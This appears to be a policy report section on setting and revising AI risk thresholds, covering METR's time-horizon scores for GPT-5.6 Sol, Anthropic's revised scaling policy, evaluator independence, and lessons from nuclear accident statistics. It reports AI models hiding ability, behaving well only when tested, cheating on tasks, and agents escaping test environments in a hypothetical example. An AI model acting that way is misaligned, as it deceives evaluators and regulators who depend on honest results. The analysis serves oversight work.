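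Testers can try to expose hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model to give correct answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, the model probably had the ability already. To detect good behaviour that is only for show, they can replay tasks from ordinary use and check whether the model behaves differently than it does in the standard tests. Both methods become less reliable as models get better at noticing small signs of a test. When testers can't rule out hidden ability or good behaviour that is only for show, a regulator should treat a good result as weaker evidence and rely more on safeguards that work even if the model is dangerous.

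### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can decide a test's result even when everyone agrees on what happened in the test. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

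Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures gives the lowest success rate, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves those runs out (40 of 70), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

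If a capability threshold were set at 40 hours, or one working week, Sol's lowest figure would be below it and the others above it. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the data could therefore choose whether its model needed stronger safeguards. A company might instead prefer a higher figure, such as 270 hours, to advertise its model.

For a safety decision, the lowest figure is the most dangerous to rely on, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. The tester should fix the loophole and run the task again. Until then, a regulator could use the higher figures to decide whether precautions are necessary. The tester should also count the cheating separately, because a developer may want to limit it whatever the model's time horizon.

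### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

In February 2026, Anthropic openly changed its policy, which is a different problem from manipulating a measurement. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It also turned some of the stricter safeguards, including protection against states stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept the safeguards it already had.

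Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on safety was slow. Third, a single company might find it impossible to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

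Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

These are serious reasons, and the first applies to any threshold that depends on an uncertain measurement. However, the revision also removed a warning level for AI that does AI research. Previously, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model now crosses the threshold only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It could therefore replace every junior researcher without crossing the threshold,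 as long as the pace of progress didn't double. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, may include some of the analysis that the old rule required.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the company could always change the policy but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi credits the company for announcing the change before breaking the rules. He still thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements between companies and governments harder.

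Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A mandatory threshold creates the same incentive for every developer. Dropping the mandatory action removes the incentive, but it also removes most of the reason for having a threshold. A better solution is to have someone other than the developer decide whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic says three more versions of its policy had taken effect by 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Publishing the changes helps critics, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to reject them.

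An image caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* states that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competitive pressure grew. The caption gives no source, and it probably combines two separate findings. One is METR's December 2025 count, which found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published company policies. METR did not say that those nine companies had moved their thresholds.

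The other is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It grades nine companies and names four that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost", which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) changed to "moving the goalposts". The evidence therefore supports a count of four companies, and it concerns changes to the action that a threshold triggers, not necessarily to the level of the threshold.

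Four companies is still a lot, because they build many of the most capable models. One of the institute's reviewers also objected that all the developers allow themselves to apply their rules more loosely when competitors don't apply similar ones. If each company's rule depends on the others, all of them can loosen their rules because one has a weak framework.

### What the remedies leave open

The simplest remedy is for a regulator to define the occurrence, the exposure, the baseline and the scoring rule before a test begins, and not apply later changes to a model already under assessment. But a definition that never changes will miss new kinds of harm, and anyone with the power to update it can also weaken it.

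Limits on both the rate and the total catch the trivial agent-hours and the ten small releases, but they miss activity that a developer doesn't report, such as internal use, or moves to another company. A total limit also lowers the permitted rate as use grows, so developers will see it as a penalty for success and have another reason to understate how much people use their models.

A scenario model is harder to steer towards a desired answer if different people estimate each factor. If four factors multiply to a risk of 1 in 500 per year and the limit is 1 in 1,000, someone can get below the limit by reducing each factor by 16%, since 0.84⁴ is slightly less than a half. No single reduction would look suspicious. A regulator could give each factor to a different team and not tell any of them the limit or the other teams' answers. The teams might still all be too optimistic, and they would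 need some information about each other's factors, because the factors are rarely independent.

Independent evaluators could check all of this, but their independence depends partly on who pays them. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payment from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limits the independence of outside testing. OpenAI also indicated that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, too late to prevent harm during that period. Anthropic promises outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest, but Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires one only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed significant parts of the Risk Report before publishing it.

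In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do so too, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Even with that access, evaluators may go easy on a developer that chooses them and decides whether to hire them again. To reduce that pressure, a regulator could charge all developers a fee, use the money to pay evaluators, and assign them at random. Evaluators might still hope for a job at one of the companies, and few people have the necessary skills.

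Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Competitors have the expertise and an incentive to find faults, but they would also benefit from delaying a rival. Two companies that review each other might also both be lenient.

Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation combined with tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. For example, evaluators could see every test question and incident, while the public saw the method and the results. This would keep tests unpredictable and avoid publishing instructions for attackers, but the public would have to trust the evaluators on anything it couldn't see.

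Penalties have to be large enough that a company expects to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a release at a cost of $500 million, and the company thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught if it hides the incident. Reporting then has the lower expected cost only if the fine is above $2.5 billion, which is 2,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. A regulator can make reporting more likely by protecting employees who report concealment and by treating companies leniently if they report their own incidents quickly.

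Even a large fine for concealing incidents doesn't affect a developer that never looks for them, because it has nothing to conceal. The law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor for incidents, and to set minimum standards for what they must record and how quickly someone must review it. Evaluators could test compliance by planting harmless fake incidents and counting how many the developer finds. If it finds only six of 20, its reported total is probably far too low, although real incidents may be harder or easier to detect than planted ones.

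## Revising the threshold as AI and its use change

A threshold can stop limiting risk even if nobody games it, because models improve, people use them more, and attackers and defenders learn. A regulator therefore has to decide which parts of a threshold may change and how easily.

### The four parts that can go out of date

In the earlier example, the tolerated number is the 0.5% yearly limit on the chance of a major outbreak, and the forecasters' estimates are a very simple risk model. The capability threshold is a 15% success rate among novices using AI, and the laboratory trial is the test.

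Suppose companies selling DNA start screening every order, and forecasters lower their estimate of the risk at a 25% success rate from 0.7% to 0.5%. The capability threshold then rises from 15% to 25%, even though the acceptable level of risk has not changed.

| Part | What makes it out of date | How it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated number | People's values change, or the benefits of AI do | Rarely, after public debate |
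| Risk model | New evidence about attackers, defences, use or incidents | Whenever the evidence changes |
| Capability threshold | The risk model changes | By recalculation from the new risk model |
| Test | Models reach the top of its range, or learn to recognise it | As soon as a better test exists |

The maximum tolerated risk should be hard to change because it is a value judgement, and a more capable model is no reason to revise it. If a risk above 0.5% a year was unacceptable before a company trained its model, it is still unacceptable when the model's risk turns out to be higher than that. People might reasonably accept more risk if AI began to prevent many deaths, but a developer can always claim that its next model will do so.

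### Why thresholds go out of date

The simplest reason to revise the threshold is growth in use, which raises the expected number of accidents even if the rate per agent-hour stays the same. Test results don't change, so only someone who tracks total use will notice the increase.

Capabilities are also growing quickly. In a May 2026 analysis of hacking ability, AISI estimated that one general measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. Attackers' use of AI can change almost as fast. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Jackson and colleagues point out in their white paper on cyber thresholds that in less than a year, the threat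 had changed from AI that assists people to AI that runs multi-stage attacks itself. A risk model from early 2025 that assumed a person directed each step would have underestimated how many attacks one group can attempt.

A test cannot show the limit of a model's ability when the model completes nearly all the tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the suite could not show whether a model that completed nearly all its tasks was above or below a capability threshold of 40 hours. Until a harder test exists, the safe rule is to treat a model at the top of the test's range as having crossed any threshold beyond it. When a new test is introduced, testers should run it and the old one on the same few models, so that they can tell whether a higher score comes from a more capable model or an easier test.

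A model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, its abilities also depend on prompts and tools. A test at launch can't cover tools that people build later.

Better defences can make a threshold too strict. If companies start fixing software flaws in days instead of weeks and the success rate of attacks falls from 6% to 3%, a capability threshold based on the old rate blocks models whose expected damage is now half what it was. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained that most risk models represent a single moment, with a likely attack against an assumed defence, even though attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month.

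The baseline for a limit on marginal risk also becomes outdated. Replacing it with this year's figures would hide the help that attackers already get from AI. It would be better to keep the last reliable figures from before attackers used AI widely, and adjust them only for factors unrelated to AI, such as the number of companies online.

### How a yearly review fares

If a capability doubles every *d* months and a regulator reviews the threshold every *T* months, the capability grows between reviews by a factor of

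2^(T ÷ d).

A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold between yearly reviews. If risk rises in proportion, a developer whose best model carries a quarter of the permitted risk at one review will have a model at twice the limit by the next.

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Highest safe starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 84% of the limit |
| 4 months | 2 times | 50% |
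| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 12 months | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 64 times | 1.6% |

Risk may not rise in proportion to capability. An eightfold improvement in planning experiments may add little risk if terrorists still can't obtain the materials, while a small improvement may add a lot if it supplies the last missing step. Growth in use can also increase the total risk. If the risk per use rises eightfold and use triples over the same year, the total risk grows 24-fold.

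### Updating the estimate after an incident

When an incident happens, an analyst has to combine it with what they believed before. The usual tool for a rate of events is the Gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the rate λ with two numbers, *a* and *b*. These work like a record of *a* imaginary events in *b* units of exposure, so the mean rate is *a*/*b*. An analyst who starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10,000 therefore has a mean rate of 1.0 in 10,000.

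The prior weight on each possible rate is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ). If events are independent, the chance of seeing *k* of them in *t* units is proportional to λ^k × exp(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+k−1) × exp(−(b+t)λ),

which is another Gamma distribution, with a + k events in b + t units. So the analyst just adds the real record to the imaginary one. If one event happens in the next 500 units, the new mean is

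(1 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 500) = 1.9 in 10,000.

The estimate has almost doubled, but it is still far below the 20 in 10,000 that the 500 units alone would suggest. How far it moves depends on how much imaginary exposure the analyst started with:

| Prior record | Mean before | Mean after one event in 500 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 events in 1,000 units | 1.0 in 10,000 | 7.3 in 10,000 |
| 1 event in 10,000 units | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
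| 10 events in 100,000 units | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |

With a limit of 1.5 in 10,000, the same incident puts a developer over the limit under two of these priors but not under the third. A developer that chose its prior after the incident could choose the result, so the regulator should require developers to set the prior in advance. One way to choose the prior's weight is to ask experts how much exposure without an event would persuade them to halve their estimate. For a prior equivalent to one event in 10,000 units, that exposure is another 10,000 units.

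By the same formula, units without an event should lower the mean slowly. If the 500 units had passed without an event, the mean would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.95 in 10,000. After the incident, the mean would return to 1.0 only after another 9,500 units without an event.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, so it gives experience with an old model as much weight as experience with a new one. When a developer replaces a model, an analyst can shrink the old record while keeping its mean rate, for example from one event in 10,000 units to half an event in 5,000. One event in the next 500 units would then raise the mean rate to 2.7 events in 10,000 units. Before the results arrive, the analyst again has to judge how much to shrink the record.

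Catastrophes are too rare for us to learn much about them directly from this kind of counting. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* instead treats the worst accidents as the fraction of lesser incidents that escalate. It starts with engineers' judgements about core melt and updates them using the less severe incidents.

### What the nuclear record says about predicted rates

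The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in the 14,766 reactor-years that power reactors worldwide had accumulated by the end of 2011. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. The interval includes the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 but not the 1975 estimate.

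Other researchers get different totals from much the same history. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years. He counted the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 separately, because each contributed its own reactor-years to the total. Rose and Sweeting counted them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Raju also included partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Rose and Sweeting left these out but included a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland.

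The last column below gives the probability of at least that many events if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and the events were independent:

| Count | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 0.02% |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 0.5% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 6% |

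Whether the world's reactors have met the benchmark therefore depends on what counts as an event. Raju's count of eight is right for the expected number of damaged cores. For a statistical test, Fukushima should count once, so the 0.02% figure overstates the evidence. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, counted three to five events where the benchmark rate implies about one. They called the gap worrisome but warned that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions.

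The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because the 1975 study was about American plants. Only one of Rose and Sweeting's four accidents, Three Mile Island, was in the United States, which had accumulated 3,731 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 17%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the estimate.

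Raju mainly disputed the much lower rates that manufacturers claimed for new designs, between 1 and 7 per 10 million reactor-years. Starting with equal weight on every rate, he calculated from the record that the chance of the true rate being as low as 1 in 10 million is about 4 in a trillion trillion. He reports that his conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially over time. This is strong evidence against applying such rates to the reactors that produced the record, but weaker evidence about designs that had hardly operated. An AI developer could likewise object that the record is weaker evidence about a new design whenever a regulator judges its new model by an old model's incidents.

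*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that defenders of the nuclear industry's method say critics ignore how little many assessments cover, often only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant. This excuses the analysts, but a regulator would still be wrong to compare such a partial figure with a limit on total risk. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. Raju notes that if each generator failed independently one year in ten, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

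The dispute is harder to settle because there is no official public list of nuclear accidents. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, had to reconstruct the history from published literature. Countries report the more serious events to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Rose and Sweeting found that these reports stay public for only 12 months. AI regulators could avoid this problem cheaply by keeping a permanent record with enough detail for others to count the events again under a different definition.

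### What changed after the accidents

After Three Mile Island in 1979, plants got their own control-room simulators and risk models, as well as new emergency instructions. Fukushima led designers towards reactors that can remove leftover heat for long periods without mains power or diesel generators. The industry revised its risk models and safeguards, but the NRC did not raise its benchmark after Fukushima to match the accident record.

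The revisions seem to have prevented many accidents, but not the worst ones. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl in 1986, with no significant change in how often an incident became extremely costly. Wheatley and colleagues used a larger database and found that the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while extreme losses became a larger share of the total. Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their data. Better safety systems may suppress small failures more effectively than large ones, or the industry may have begun to report more small accidents. In either case, an AI regulator who saw minor incidents fall by 70% shouldn't conclude that the risk of catastrophe had fallen by the same amount.

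### Learning from accident precursors

The NRC has had a way to learn from smaller events since 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff screen every event report that plants file and analyse the ones that look serious. If a plant loses outside power, for example, they calculate the probability of core damage given that loss and anything else that was broken at the time. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

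An event generally counts as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 it is a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. Some plants have a higher cut-off for events such as shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant caused an automatic shutdown. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, which was below the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so the event was not a precursor.

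US nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Commission staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would give them less than 3% of the weight.

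AI regulators could score incidents in the same way. Suppose that in one year agents escape their test environments 20 times, each time with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and break into an outside company once, with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes for that year is 0.0012, or about one per 830 years, and the break-in accounts for 83% of the total. A limit of one per 1,000 years would call for action even though nobody was hurt.

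These scores depend on the risk model behind them. The NRC has a separate model of each plant, and nobody has anything comparable for AI agents. Evaluators could start by recording which safeguards failed, which remained to prevent serious harm, and whether the remaining ones would have stopped a more capable model. NRC staff also use their programme to check whether the agency's other safety programmes work, and regulators could use AI incidents to test their own assumptions in the same way.

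### A procedure for revising the limit

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that new evidence, and not only a set schedule, should trigger a review. Their examples were the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results and the failure of a core assumption. A regulator could also include a large rise in use, a serious precursor event and a model reaching the maximum score on a test.

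People can notice that an assumption has failed only if someone has written it down. The participants wanted a register that lists each assumption, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it, so that the assumptions could be checked against new incident reports, threat intelligence or usage logs. They also doubted that the few people who do this work could keep up. Sensitivity analysis would help by showing which inputs hardly affect the result and can wait for the next full review.

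An expiry date catches changes that trigger no review. It should apply to the developer's risk estimate, and with it the permission to operate, but not to the limit. If the limit expired, a developer would benefit from delaying the review. The date can follow from the safety margin:

time to expiry = doubling time × log₂(safety margin).

If the risk doubles every four months and the estimate is a third of the limit, it should expire after about six months.

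Lowering a capability threshold should be easier than raising it. An evaluator or the regulator could lower one immediately on credible evidence, for perhaps 60 days while others check that evidence. To raise one, a developer should have to show that risk would stay within the same tolerated level, using new data on defences or a trial that its own staff did not run. The regulator would then decide, with advice from evaluators who did not build the developer's risk model. Workshop participants similarly wanted to bar organisations from auditing a developer to which they had provided services.

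Each revision should come with the old and new figures, and a third figure calculated by applying the old method to the new data. Suppose a developer's estimate falls from 8 to 4 in 10,000, but the old method would now give 9. The estimate would have risen slightly under the old method, so the entire fall comes from the change of method. That change may be justified, but a reader who saw only the 8 and the 4 would think the product had become safer.

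### Limits that are stale and limits that always yield

An outdated capability threshold can allow eight times the intended risk within a year. Raising the tolerated risk to accommodate every new model has a similar but more gradual effect. If a regulator raises it by half at each of three reviews a year, the tolerated risk will be 3.4 times the original after one year and 11 times after two. An outdated capability threshold is easier to detect because a new risk estimate will exceed the tolerated level. If the regulator has already raised that level, the same estimate will fall within it and won't reveal the problem.

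A threshold that nobody can change also has problems. The NRC never removed the one-in-a-million guideline for large releases from its policy statement, but it used a different measure for its decisions. AI companies and officials would probably find similar ways around a limit they considered absurd, and outsiders might struggle to tell which number was in use.

The process for changing the tolerated number should therefore be slow. A regulator could review the number every five years, or earlier if the legislature asks, and publish the reasons for any proposed change and its expected effect on deaths and losses before deciding. Any increase should apply only to models whose training starts after the decision, so that no developer can argue for a higher limit to get a model it has already built under the limit.
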